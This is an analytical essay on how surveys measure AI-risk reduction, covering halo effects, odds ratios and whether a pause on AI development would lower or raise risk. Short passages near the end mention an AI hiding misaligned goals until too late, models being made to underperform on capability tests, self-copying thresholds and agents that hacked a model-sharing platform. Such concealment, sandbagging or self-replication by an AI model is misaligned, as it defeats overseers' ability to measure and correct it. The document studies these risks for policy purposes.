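The Forecasting Research Institute organised a debate about AI risk between a worried group, whose median estimate of the risk was 20%, and a sceptical group, whose median was 0.12%. Halving the risk would remove 10 percentage points from the first estimate but only 0.06 from the second. Members of the two groups could therefore agree about how a law would work and what share of disasters it would prevent, yet differ more than a hundredfold on how many percentage points it would take off the risk.

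The two people might still support the same law. If the catastrophe would kill all eight billion people alive, a reduction of 10 percentage points prevents 800 million deaths on average, and a reduction of 0.06 points prevents 4.8 million. Either would easily justify an inexpensive reporting rule. They are more likely to disagree about a measure that costs trillions of dollars or delays medical advances that would save millions of lives.

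People can also agree on the reduction in percentage points but disagree on the proportion of the risk it removes. If the sceptic and the worried person both expect a law to lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points, the sceptic thinks it would remove 83% of the risk, while the worried person thinks it would remove 0.5%.

### Summarising a panel's answers

The method used to combine a panel's estimates can change the apparent size of the effect. The table gives an example with a hypothetical panel of three people who judged the same law.

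| Respondent | Risk without the law | Risk with the law | Absolute reduction | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.05 points | 50% |
| B | 1% | 0.9% | 0.1 points | 10% |
| C | 20% | 10% | 10 points | 50% |

The median risk is 1% without the law and 0.9% with it, so the reduction calculated from these medians is 10%. But the median of the three individual reductions is 50%, because two of the three people think the law would halve the risk. The first figure is so much lower only because B, the one person who doubts the law, happens to have the middle estimate of the risk.

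One of the two summaries can even show an increase in risk while the other shows a reduction. If B thought the law would raise the risk from 1% to 2%, the median risk would double, but the median individual answer would still be a 50% reduction.

A relative reduction calculated from means has a different drawback, because it weights each person in proportion to their starting estimate. C therefore counts 200 times as much as A in the table, where the mean risk falls from about 7.0% to 3.65%, a reduction of 48%, and almost all of this fall comes from C. The Delphi results are means, so the 44% reduction for dangerous capabilities mostly reflects the views of the experts who were most worried about them. The 68% reduction in the biorisk study is a ratio of medians and has the drawback of medians instead.

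A geometric mean avoids both problems. For three people, it is the cube root of the product of their answers. The geometric mean risk in the table falls from 1.26% to 0.77%, a reduction of 39%. Averaging the three proportional changes in the same way also gives 39%. But the method does not work if anyone answers 0%.

The simplest remedy is to publish each person's two answers together. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could check how much the typical expert's relative reduction differs from the reduction in the means.

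### Odds ratios and the choice of measure

Relative reductions behave oddly when a risk is very high. To halve a 90% risk, a law would have to raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 10% to 55%, a much greater achievement than raising it from 80% to 90% by halving a 20% risk. Statisticians often use odds to deal with this. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a 20% risk has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An *odds ratio* compares the odds with and without a measure:

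**odds ratio = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] ÷ [p₀ / (1 − p₀)]**

Here p₀ is the probability of catastrophe without the measure and p₁ the probability with it. An odds ratio below 1 means the measure lowers the risk. For a fall from 20% to 10%, the odds ratio is 0.111/0.25, or about 0.44. A fall from 90% to 80% has exactly the same odds ratio, although the relative reduction is only 11%. The next table compares halving the probability with halving the odds.

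| Starting risk | After halving the probability | After halving the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.06% | 0.06% |
| 20% | 10% | 11.1% |
| 50% | 25% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 45% | 81.8% |

For small risks, the odds ratio and the ratio of probabilities are nearly the same. They differ a little in the Delphi results, where the odds ratio is 0.38 for competitive dynamics, 0.50 for dangerous capabilities and 0.67 for environmental harm. The difference is large for people who think a catastrophe is likely.

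An odds ratio can also make a measure sound far more useful than it is. In the earlier example of three developers who each have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe, shutting one down cuts the odds of a catastrophe by 81% but lowers its probability only from 99.2% to 96%.

A legislator weighing a law against its costs needs to know the absolute reduction, because the lives and money it can be expected to save depend on how far the probability of catastrophe falls. The absolute reduction also matters when choosing between risks with equally bad outcomes. Cutting a 20% risk by a tenth prevents more expected harm than cutting a 2% risk by half, because the first lowers the probability by 2 percentage points and the second by 1.

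Relative reductions are better than percentage-point reductions for applying someone else's judgement to your own estimate of the risk. If a specialist puts the risk at 20% and thinks a law would prevent half of all catastrophes, a minister who puts the risk at 2% can conclude that the law would lower her own estimate by 1 point. This works if the law would prevent the same share of the catastrophes she expects. It can fail if the specialist expects most catastrophes to come from misaligned AI and she expects them to come from terrorists. At high baselines, an odds ratio may carry over better, although no measure is certain to stay constant across different people's baselines.

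If one person compares two laws for the same catastrophe and from the same baseline, all three measures rank the two laws in the same order. The law that leaves the lower probability has the larger absolute reduction, the larger relative reduction and the lower odds ratio.

Some regulators look only at the risk that remains after mitigation. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri and colleagues say that most established risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". With mitigation, the risk from misalignment falls below 10%, while the risk from dangerous capabilities stays above it despite falling by more percentage points. But the researchers describe 10% as a reference level for comparing risks, not an objective threshold, and acknowledge that small changes to their severity scale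 could move a risk across it.

### Eliciting very small probabilities

If a survey accepts only whole percentages, a sceptic who thinks a law would cut the risk from 0.12% to 0.06% has to enter 0% twice, and her answers don't show that she expects the law to halve the risk. One decimal place doesn't help, because both numbers round to 0.1%. Rounding can also exaggerate an effect. With whole percentages, a fall from 0.6% to 0.4% is recorded as a fall from 1% to 0%, so a reduction of a third looks like complete elimination. Finer scales improve accuracy in geopolitical forecasting, and the case for them is even stronger when the estimates are below 1%.

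The Delphi scale made 20% an easier answer to give than 0.1%. An expert who used whole points could not give catastrophe a probability between 0% and 1%. An expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly over the five levels would have given it 20%, close to the panel's highest means. Nobody knows how many experts answered this way.

Specialists can struggle with response scales even in their own field. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), medical experts estimated probabilities for oesophageal cancer by marking a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. They were uncomfortable with the line because it gave them so little to go by. Asking them to picture 100 patients with particular characteristics didn't solve the problem, because the disease is rare in the Netherlands and they found the task demanding, if not impossible. The researchers also tried lotteries, but these took too long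 and often involved situations the experts found hard to imagine. AI forecasters have even less experience to draw on, since no AI catastrophe of the kind they have to estimate has happened.

Expressing a probability as a frequency, such as 12 in 10,000, may still help people understand it. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for probabilities below 1%, which would otherwise need decimals. It also warns against changing the second number when comparing risks, because some people see 1 in 700 as a greater risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is larger. The sceptic's law would reduce the risk from about 1 in 833 to 1 in 1,667, which a hurried reader could take for an increase. Writing the change as "from 12 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000" makes that mistake much less likely.

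The evidence for frequencies is mixed, though. *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014) cites an experiment by Joslyn and Nichols in which people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency. In another series of experiments, the format mattered much less than whether the information matched the decision. People deciding whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots made few errors when they knew the probability of such winds. These experiments tested how well people understand probabilities, which may differ from how well they can produce them.

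The format of a question can greatly change people's answers. In a public survey connected with the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median estimate of existential risk was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds, a difference of nearly six orders of magnitude. The odds version may also have given different examples of probabilities, which could explain some or all of the difference.

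In the discussion under *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter expects experts to be less affected than the public, and superforecasters less still, because they are more used to probabilities. Another replies that even a thousandfold drop in superforecasters' estimates would be a massive difference. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* lists better methods for eliciting low probabilities among the five topics the tournament's organisers most want to study.

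Some critics object to using forecasting tournaments for rare disasters. *False Dichotomy Alert* (2022), a defence of research on superforecasters, quotes Taleb and colleagues as calling the approach "simply wrong". They prefer extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that uses the largest events on record to estimate the chance of even larger ones. This method can't be applied to AI catastrophes because there is no record of past ones, though it may work well for floods and market crashes.

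Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by asking for the proportion directly. A sceptic who has no idea whether the risk is 0.1% or 0.001% may still have a considered view on whether a law would halve it. But her answer can't be converted into percentage points until she chooses a baseline, and the reduction would be 100 times as large at 0.1% as at 0.001%.

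## Do respondents distinguish one measure from another?

The Delphi panel expected mitigation to help with all 24 of the risks it judged, and by similar amounts on the severity scale. The 51 experts in the 2023 practices survey agreed with nearly every practice listed. Experts may answer this way because most of the measures would help. But someone who favors AI regulation in general could give the same answers without considering any measure separately, and those ratings would not help a government choose between two measures.

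### The halo effect and the affect heuristic

The halo effect is the tendency for an overall impression to influence judgements of separate qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named it in *A Constant Error in Psychological Ratings* (1920), after studying how army officers rated the men under them. The officers had to judge physique, intelligence, leadership and character separately, but the ratings rose and fell together. Among three of the raters, ratings of physique had an average correlation of 0.31 with intelligence, 0.39 with leadership and 0.28 with character, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Thorndike thought these correlations were too high, and too similar to one another, to reflect the men's actual qualities.

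Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson tested the idea in *The Halo Effect* (1977). Students watched one of two versions of a filmed interview with a college instructor who had a European accent. He was warm in one and cold in the other. Students who saw the warm version tended to find his looks, mannerisms and accent appealing, while those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The students didn't notice that their liking for him had affected these judgements.

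The *affect heuristic* is a mental shortcut in which people use a feeling of liking or dislike in place of a harder judgement. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, asked people to rate various technologies and activities. People tended to judge things with high benefits as low in risk, especially when they had to answer quickly. In a second experiment, participants read about only the risks or only the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power. Those who read that the benefits were high tended to think the risks were lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks.

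In a survey of AI policy, a halo effect would lead someone who favours regulation to rate licensing, audits and whistleblower protections as effective, and someone who distrusts it to rate none of them as effective. The affect heuristic would also influence their views on cost, so the supporter would think the measures cheap and the opponent would think them expensive. Stronger measures often cost more. A cap on training compute, for example, would probably do more than a reporting form, and would certainly cost more. If respondents rate the most effective measures as the cheapest, researchers should suspect that the ratings partly reflect feelings about regulation in general.

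Respondents may also have answered too quickly to distinguish carefully between measures. According to *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), the full paper on the practices survey, the median respondent finished in 11 minutes. That allows about 13 seconds for each of the 50 statements, or 22 seconds for someone who answered only the 30 compulsory ones.

### Splitting a rating into its parts

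Researchers can look for a halo by dividing each rating into four parts:

**rating = overall mean + respondent effect + measure effect + remainder**

The respondent effect is how far a person's average rating is from the overall mean, and the measure effect is how far a measure's average rating is from that mean. The remainder is what is left of a rating after subtracting the overall mean and both effects. It includes the effect of any special reason a person has for liking or disliking a particular measure. In this invented example, three people rate three measures from 0 (useless) to 100 (completely effective).

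| | Audits | Incident reporting | Licensing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporter of regulation | 86 | 78 | 76 | 80 |
| Moderate | 52 | 52 | 46 | 50 |
| Sceptic | 24 | 20 | 16 | 20 |
| Average | 54 | 50 | 46 | 50 |

The supporter's average is 30 points above the overall mean of 50, and the average for audits is 4 points above that mean. Adding both differences to 50 gives a predicted score of 84 for her on audits. She gave them 86, so the remainder is 2.

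Each part's contribution to the variation is the sum of its squared values across the nine cells. This sum is 5,400 for the respondent effects, 96 for the measure effects and 16 for the remainders. Differences between respondents therefore account for 98.0% of the variation, and differences between measures for only 1.7%.

Even so, all three respondents put licensing last, and none puts anything above audits. The measure effect is small, but the remainder is smaller still, which suggests the effect is real. A legislator could conclude that this panel slightly prefers audits to licensing, but not that it sees a large difference between them.

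Similar averages can also occur without a halo. Suppose the first of the three people instead rated the measures 80, 50 and 20, the second rated them 20, 80 and 50, and the third rated them 50, 20 and 80. Every measure and every person would average 50, and all the variation would be in the remainder. Each person would have distinguished sharply between the measures, but the published averages would not show this.

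A large respondent effect may also reflect careful thought. The sceptic could have considered each measure and concluded that all three would fail for the same reason, perhaps because developers would move abroad. The decomposition can't distinguish her from someone who dislikes regulation and didn't read the questions.

### Checks for a general attitude

Thorndike's method was to look at correlations between items that should have little to do with each other. People who expect pre-training risk assessments to work will naturally expect pre-deployment ones to work too. People who rate background checks for directors unusually highly have less reason to do the same for screening of DNA orders. If unrelated pairs correlate almost as strongly as related ones, a general attitude is probably influencing the ratings.

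Factor analysis extends this to the whole list by looking for a few underlying scores, or factors, that would explain many answers at once. In a 50-item survey, a single factor would account for 51% of the variation if every pair of items had a correlation of 0.5, and 12% if every pair had a correlation of 0.1. Small samples inflate the largest factor's share. Even if 51 people answered 50 questions at random, it would be roughly 7 or 8%.

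A respondent who gives the same answer all the way down a page may have stopped reading, or may sincerely "strongly agree" with every item on a list of good ideas. Researchers can tell which by including a statement that contradicts another one, since nobody who is paying attention should strongly agree with both.

Surveys can get a clearer result by including a *decoy*, a proposal that sounds plausible but should do nothing about catastrophes, such as moving a national AI office to another ministry without changing its powers or budget. If experts rate licensing at 4.1 out of 5 and the decoy at 3.6, most of licensing's lead over the midpoint of 3 has little to do with licensing itself. In a survey that asks for probabilities, the reduction respondents attribute to the decoy shows how much they would attribute to any policy.

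Some people will give opinions about things that don't exist. In *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), Bishop, Oldendick and colleagues asked residents of the Cincinnati area about a fictitious "Public Affairs Act", and about a third gave an opinion. Experts might be less likely to give an opinion on a fictitious AI policy, but nobody seems to have tested this.

A *dose test* asks about a weaker and a stronger version of the same measure, such as inspections once a year and once a month. If both versions get the same estimate, respondents are probably reacting to the idea of inspections and not to what the inspectors would do. Showing the two versions to different people works best, because anyone who sees both will realise that the stronger one should get a larger estimate.

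The best-known failure of a dose test comes from environmental economics. Desvousges and colleagues (1993), in *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation*, asked separate groups how much they would pay to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 migrating birds from dying in oil ponds. The mean answers were $80, $78 and $88. A dose test of AI policy would need care because a stronger rule isn't always expected to work better. Someone could reasonably think that very strict licensing would drive developers abroad while moderate licensing would not.

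### The 2023 practices survey

None of the surveys of AI measures is known to have tested for halo, but their published results allow some of these checks. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* is the most useful because it gives the mean and variance of the ratings for each of its 50 practices. The variance of the 50 means is about 0.10, and the average variance of the ratings within a practice is about 0.69. Differences between practices therefore account for about 13% of the total variation.

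This share is small, but the experts clearly preferred some practices to others. If they had seen no difference, chance alone would have produced a variance of only about 0.015 between the means. The other 87% combines respondent effects with residual variation, and separating them requires the individual answers. Schuett and colleagues have published the anonymised ratings, so another researcher could do this.

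The paper includes a cluster analysis, which groups respondents with similar patterns of answers. It produced four groups, but they were poorly separated. If the field were divided into enthusiasts who approved of everything and sceptics who approved of nothing, the groups should have been clearer. This is only weak evidence against a halo effect, because attitudes that vary gradually from one person to the next wouldn't form separate groups.

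The paper reports stronger overall agreement among company staff than among other respondents, but its figures for individual practices give little evidence that this reflects a general attitude. Staff gave higher average ratings than everyone else to 28 practices and lower ratings to 22. Across all 50 practices, their ratings average 1.42, against 1.39 for everyone else. The 1.42 doesn't match the overall mean of 1.54 that the paper reports for staff.

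| Practice | Company staff | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Letting rival companies' researchers examine a model before release | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| Pausing if dangerous capabilities appear | 1.36 | 1.91 |
| Registering large training runs with a government body | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Notifying a government body before release | 0.55 | 1.23 |

Company staff supported scrutiny by their peers much more than other respondents did, and supported pausing or involving the government less. This pattern could not arise if respondents simply favored all safety practices equally. However, none of the differences for individual practices was statistically significant, and at most 25 company staff answered each question.

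One survey item unintentionally tested whether respondents approve of measures they don't understand. It asked whether companies should adopt an "enterprise risk management" framework, and *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* suggests that many respondents didn't know what this was. A quarter answered "I don't know", which is some evidence against automatic approval. But about three-quarters of those who did give a rating agreed, a share not far below the survey's average.

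The list also includes a weaker and a stronger version of roughly the same measure. Experts gave ordinary information security standards a mean agreement of 1.48 and "military-grade" security, which would eventually match that of intelligence agencies, a mean of 1.40. The gap is well within the margin of error. Experts may still have expected the stronger version to reduce risk more, since their agreement also reflects what each practice would cost.

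### The Delphi panel's 24 reductions

Saeri and colleagues asked about a single package of mitigations, so their results show whether experts thought it would help more with some risks than with others, but not how they compared individual measures. The falls in mean severity differed little, from 0.36 to 0.53 points, although the risks ranged from toxic content to weapons.

Experts could produce this result by habitually making the same adjustment for every risk. The median fall in mean severity across the 24 risks was 0.44, and an expert would get that fall for any risk by moving 44 of her 100 points down one level of severity.

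The answers about the risk of harm to AI systems themselves make it more plausible that respondents answered out of habit. The severity scale didn't cover such harm, and experts told the researchers that they struggled to apply it. But the mean severity of this risk fell within the same narrow range as all the others. It is odd that experts who were unsure what they were measuring expected such an ordinary reduction, though this risk isn't a true decoy, since real mitigations might help AI systems.

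The same experts drew much sharper distinctions elsewhere in the survey. They judged the public highly vulnerable to nearly every risk but only minimally to moderately responsible for addressing it. They considered companies that supply computing power and data largely insulated from AI risks, with a few sensible exceptions such as environmental harm and cyberattacks. The panel could therefore tell items apart. The similar falls they predicted across risks may be due more to the vague description of the mitigations, which gave them little reason to expect a larger fall for one risk than for another.

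### Evidence that experts do discriminate

RAND's panel put voluntary safety standards near the top of its list and mandatory ones near the bottom. A respondent's general tendency to rate high or low can't create this gap, because it shifts all of that person's ratings equally. The contrast is especially informative because both kinds of standard could contain the same rules.

But a halo effect can apply to a type of measure as well as to regulation as a whole. All three categories that Romanosky and colleagues name as least promising involve compulsion. An expert who disliked compulsion could have ranked them lowest without considering how audits differ from restrictions. The panel clearly distinguished voluntary from mandatory measures, but it may not have distinguished one mandatory measure from another. Moreover, the panel rated how desirable and feasible the measures were, not how they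 would affect risk.

In the survey of 27 mitigations, the three favourites had only a small lead when experts could choose at most ten. That lead is still better evidence that experts distinguish between measures than high ratings would be, because the limit forced them to choose some measures over others.

The clearest evidence that respondents distinguish between measures comes from the nuclear study, in which experts' median estimates of the reduction in risk ranged from 9% to 25% across six policies. But these experts spent hours on their answers, and they might have distinguished much less between the policies in an 11-minute survey.

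### Why good measures can get similar ratings

Like the list of 27 mitigations, the practices survey consisted of ideas that already had supporters. Schuett and colleagues drew them from what companies were doing or planning, proposals in the literature and conversations with experts. Agreement with most of the items is therefore not suspicious in itself. But this selection makes a halo effect harder to detect, because nothing on the list deserves a low rating.

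The scale can also hide differences. In the practices survey, the median answer was "strongly agree", the highest option, for 33 of the 50 practices. An expert who strongly supported both a pre-deployment risk assessment and a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders to report flaws, could not show that she considered the first ten times as valuable. The researchers suspect that their abstract wording also raised agreement.

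Some measures may really have similar effects. The two highest-rated practices, risk assessments (1.90) and evaluations of dangerous capabilities (1.88), are nearly the same thing, since a company could hardly do the first properly without the second. Other measures may depend on a common condition, such as a regulator with enough skilled staff. Someone who doubted there would be such a regulator would be right to rate licensing, audits and compute reporting low.

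These explanations are enough to explain the high approval in the practices survey. They fit the Delphi study's results less well, because its 24 risks are so varied and its scale allowed a wide range of answers. A mixture of habit and a vague scenario seems a more likely explanation for those results.

### Questions that force a choice

Comparisons can remove a general attitude from the answers. If the same person rates two measures, the overall mean and her respondent effect cancel out when one rating is subtracted from the other:

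**difference = (measure effect 1 − measure effect 2) + (remainder 1 − remainder 2)**

In the table of invented ratings, the supporter's average is 60 points higher than the sceptic's. But the supporter rates audits 10 points above licensing and the sceptic rates them 8 points above, so they nearly agree on how the two measures compare.

Ranking is the simplest way to get comparisons, but ranking a long list is tiring. Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that worried them most rather than rank all 24, because the lower ranks would have been mostly noise. The five risks with the highest mean severity had almost identical scores, from 3.44 to 3.49, but two of them were not among the five chosen most often. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, about twice the 12.5% expected from random choices. Some of the difference between the choices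 and the severity ratings arises because experts could choose any risk but rated severity only for risks they knew about.

Researchers can combine ranking with rating. For *The Measurement of Personal Values in Survey Research* (2000), John McCarty and L. J. Shrum had some people pick their most and least important values before rating the whole list. These people put fewer values at the top of the scale and distinguished more between values than people who only gave ratings. A survey of AI policies could easily do the same by asking which measures would reduce the risk most and least before asking for any numbers.

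A *fixed budget* makes respondents give up support for one measure to show more for another. They might divide 100 points among ten measures, or use quadratic voting, in which one vote for a measure takes one credit, two take four and three take nine. In *Quadratic Voting in the Wild*, Quarfoot and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned people to quadratic voting or an ordinary rating scale, and found some initial evidence that quadratic voting gave a clearer picture of what the most strongly motivated people wanted.

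In a *pairwise comparison*, respondents judge which of two measures would reduce the risk more. A list of 27 measures has 351 possible pairs, too many for one person, but each respondent can judge a random selection. A standard statistical model then gives every measure a score. If audits score 3 and licensing scores 1, for example, the model predicts that respondents will choose audits over licensing three times out of four.

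Some of the best evidence for forced choices comes from the workplace, where halo effects are a familiar problem. In *Increasing Validity with Forced-Choice Criterion Measurement Formats* (2007), Dave Bartram found that personality questionnaires predicted managers' assessments of their staff substantially better when the managers had to choose between descriptions of an employee than when they rated each quality separately. If forced choices had only created artificial distinctions, the predictions should have become worse.

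None of these methods records the size of an effect. Someone who thinks every measure is worthless still has to rank one of them first, and a measure that wins a pairwise comparison might lower the risk by 5 percentage points or by 0.005. A survey could estimate the size by asking a few probability questions after the comparisons. Each expert would estimate the risk with and without the measure she ranked highest, the one she ranked lowest and a decoy. If she estimated the same reduction for all three, her ranking would show an order of preference but no difference in how much she expected the measures to reduce the risk.

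## Would a pause lower the risk or raise it?

Asking in a survey how much each measure would reduce the risk assumes that every measure would reduce it. Informed people who are equally worried about AI disagree about whether a pause would make an AI catastrophe less likely or more likely. Doubt about whether a measure lowers or raises the risk is called *sign uncertainty*.

In 2023, the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted an online debate about pausing AI, which the blogger Scott Alexander reviewed in *Pause For Thought*. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause meant, whether it was possible and whether it would do any good. Many of them had signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter, yet the organisers found nobody willing to defend the six-month pause it asked for.

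### More time for safety

The basic argument for a pause is that developers may otherwise not have enough time for safety research. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, points out that this holds even if AI systems do most of the research, because they need time too. Governments could also use the pause to train regulators and build the equipment that treaty inspectors would need.

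In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says a pause of a few months would probably be too short. A capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until it was too late, so developers can't rely on finding faults by testing and fixing them one at a time. He also expects developers to need to stop and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human).

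Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, turns the argument into a mathematical model with two sources of danger. *State hazard* comes from having an AI system of a given capability in use, and it adds up month by month. *Step hazard* comes from training a stronger system whose properties nobody yet knows. A pause stops step hazard but not state hazard. During the pause, researchers also build up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous.

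Gan's main scenario starts from the AI Futures Project's judgement that full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. In this scenario, the probability can fall to 8% if the developer begins with a period of safety research alone and delays no milestone by more than a year. Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, so the calculation is not a forecast but an illustration of how large the benefit could be under favourable assumptions.

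Even without rivals, whether a pause lowers or raises the risk can depend on its timing. A month's pause lowers the risk only if research during that month reduces the danger from future models by more than existing models add by staying in use. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month of research removes 8% of the risk from future models, and that existing models have a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each month. If the risk from future models is 20%, the pause removes 1.6 percentage points and adds 0.5. If developers have already taken most of the dangerous steps and only 4% remains, the pause removes about 0.3 points and still adds 0.5.

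### Hardware that piles up

Chip factories would keep running during most proposed pauses, so developers would have more computing power at the end than at the start. This *hardware overhang* could turn years of gradual progress into a single jump. Alexander argues that gradual progress is safer because people can find and fix faults in fairly simple systems before they build much stronger ones.

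In Gan's scenario, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Suppose a two-year pause begins when developers are a year away from a dangerous capability. By the end of the pause, they have 16 times as much compute and can do research four times as fast, so they reach the capability in under four months. Kokotajlo thinks that if a deal between the United States and China broke down, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as they would have had without the delay.

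Developers wouldn't have to use all the compute that builds up during a pause at once. Gan calculates that a lab that starts a year late can keep to its original pace with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and spend the rest on safety research. The overhang is therefore dangerous mainly if nothing restrains developers after the pause. Kokotajlo's team proposes a more drastic remedy, destroying the data centres built since the deal if the deal collapses. Governments may find that promise hard to keep, because by then those data centres could be running much of the economy.

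Gan's model can't show that an overhang is harmless, because it assumes the hazard of each step depends on how far capability advances, not how fast. Critics of a pause dispute the model's implication that, apart from the lost research time, training a series of stronger AI models in four months is no more dangerous than training them over a year.

### Rivals who catch up

If one country pauses and another doesn't, the second can catch up, and it may be less careful. Alexander notes that the same applies to companies, since those that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause.

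Nora Belrose argued in *AI pause will likely backfire*, a post for the 2023 debate, that a global pause was highly unlikely. She expected a partial pause to encourage illegal labs that rent computing power abroad, and to drive the least safety-conscious researchers to employers in countries without a pause. A commenter replied that she was attacking something he hadn't proposed. Instead of a pause, he wanted governments to start monitoring compute, enforce existing laws and commit to building an international regime.

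The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) estimates that if the United States halted, China would need about a year to catch up. It puts the American lead at about four to eight months, but expects catching up to take longer because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and algorithms. *Agreements Have a Clock* also gives a year, but it takes that figure from the AI Futures Project, so it isn't an independent estimate. In the model used in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

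Smaller projects could eventually catch up with a paused leader. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's compute would match its performance in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. A pause might slow algorithmic progress by leaving researchers less compute for experiments, but AI systems that do research might speed that progress up.

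Carlsmith gives a simple example of how much the effect of a pause depends on the rival's response. The chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if the rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. Assuming your country would otherwise win, a pause raises the risk by 10 percentage points if the rival keeps racing and lowers it by 40 if the rival stops too. A pause leaves the overall risk unchanged if the rival has a 20% chance of also pausing. Two forecasters who accept these numbers but put that chance at 10% and 30% would disagree about whether a pause raises or lowers the risk.

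The trailing country might pause first. *Pause from behind losing heroically* describes a race in which, under certain conditions, the trailing country does best to stop and credibly signal that it has stopped, and the leader then does best to stop too.

*Agreements Have a Clock* also finds that slowing down can raise the risk. Two domestic rules, a monthly cap on risk and a requirement to do AI research with older models, lower the probability that the leading country causes a catastrophe. But if the follower keeps racing, they raise the probability that one happens somewhere. Both rules slow the leader mainly in the late stages, when the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. The AI Futures Project wants to slow progress most in those stages, because that is when the danger is greatest and the available AI systems are most useful for safety research. Depending on whether rivals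 join in, a late slowdown may be the most valuable kind or one of the most dangerous.

### Research without new models

Belrose also objected that researchers learn little about safety without advanced models to study. She said that before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to experiment on and mostly wrote theory, much of which she considered unproductive. Other participants defended some of the early theory, and they argued at length without reaching agreement.

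The objection that a pause would leave alignment researchers without capable enough models to study has weakened with time. A pause in 2019 would have left them with almost nothing to study. In 2023, the few alignment researchers Alexander asked said they still had plenty to study in GPT-4. A pause today would leave researchers with far more capable systems, including agents like those that hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. They still couldn't study problems that appear only in stronger models.

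The rules of a pause can also restrict safety research. The simplest version that the AI Futures Project considers would make companies use all their compute to serve customers, leaving none for safety experiments. The project recommends this only as a stopgap. A later stage would reserve perhaps 25% of compute for safety research and make companies publish the results. Companies would then have less reason to use that share to improve their models, because their competitors would benefit without doing the work.

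### How the sign depends on the kind of pause

These arguments don't apply equally to every pause, so a single estimate for "a pause" could average together policies with opposite effects.

| Kind of pause | It lowers the risk if | It raises the risk if |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | the country learns enough before its lead runs out | a less careful rival takes the lead |
| Verified and international | inspectors detect cheating in time for the other side to respond | the deal collapses after years of growth in compute |
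| Triggered by dangerous capabilities | tests reveal the danger while there is still time to act | rivals are so close by then that they overtake |
| Indefinite | safety research needs decades | enforcement fails, or other dangers grow during the delay |

A verified international pause deals best with the problem of rivals, but whether it lowers or raises the risk depends largely on how it ends. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kokotajlo says that even under this plan, the chance of total catastrophe would be roughly 15%. He also thinks that under current conditions AIs would more likely than not turn on humanity. The difference between these estimates doesn't measure the effect of a pause, because they describe different outcomes, the plan includes much more than a pause, and a world in which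 the two governments reach such an agreement is probably safer for other reasons.

According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the AI 2040 plan puts the chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% without an agreement and 12% with one that holds. With a 48% chance of collapse, the average risk stays at 20% if the risk after a collapse is about 29%. Someone who expects an overhang to push the risk after a collapse above that level should expect the agreement to raise the overall risk.

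Such an agreement becomes harder to sustain over time, even if both sides comply. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a country that cheats can reach the frozen frontier faster as its stock of chips grows, which leaves the other side less time to respond. The time the follower needs to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. In the paper's main example, cooperation remains worthwhile for both countries for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The pause in *AI 2040* lasts five years, so it would need considerably more favorable conditions than those in the example.

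A triggered pause begins only when models show a dangerous ability. In the 2023 debate, an anonymous researcher at a large AI company suggested halting development once a model could do, for example, 80% of the tasks involved in copying itself to other computers, with 80% reliability. The think tank IFP has since proposed thresholds for automated AI research. If developers crossed one, the policy would encourage them to move resources into applications or safety. MIRI's *Summary* of its research agenda calls for an "off switch", the legal and technical means to halt development, which governments could build now and use after a warning shot.

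Such a pause wastes less time on models that pose little danger and gives researchers better ones to study. But it depends on measurements that may fail. The AI Futures Project warns that companies might deliberately make their models underperform on tests, and that by the time everyone agrees AI has passed one milestone, it may have passed more dangerous ones. Alexander adds that the ideal pause would last almost exactly as long as the leader's lead, which nobody knows precisely. A government that overestimated the lead by a few months could make an otherwise beneficial pause harmful.

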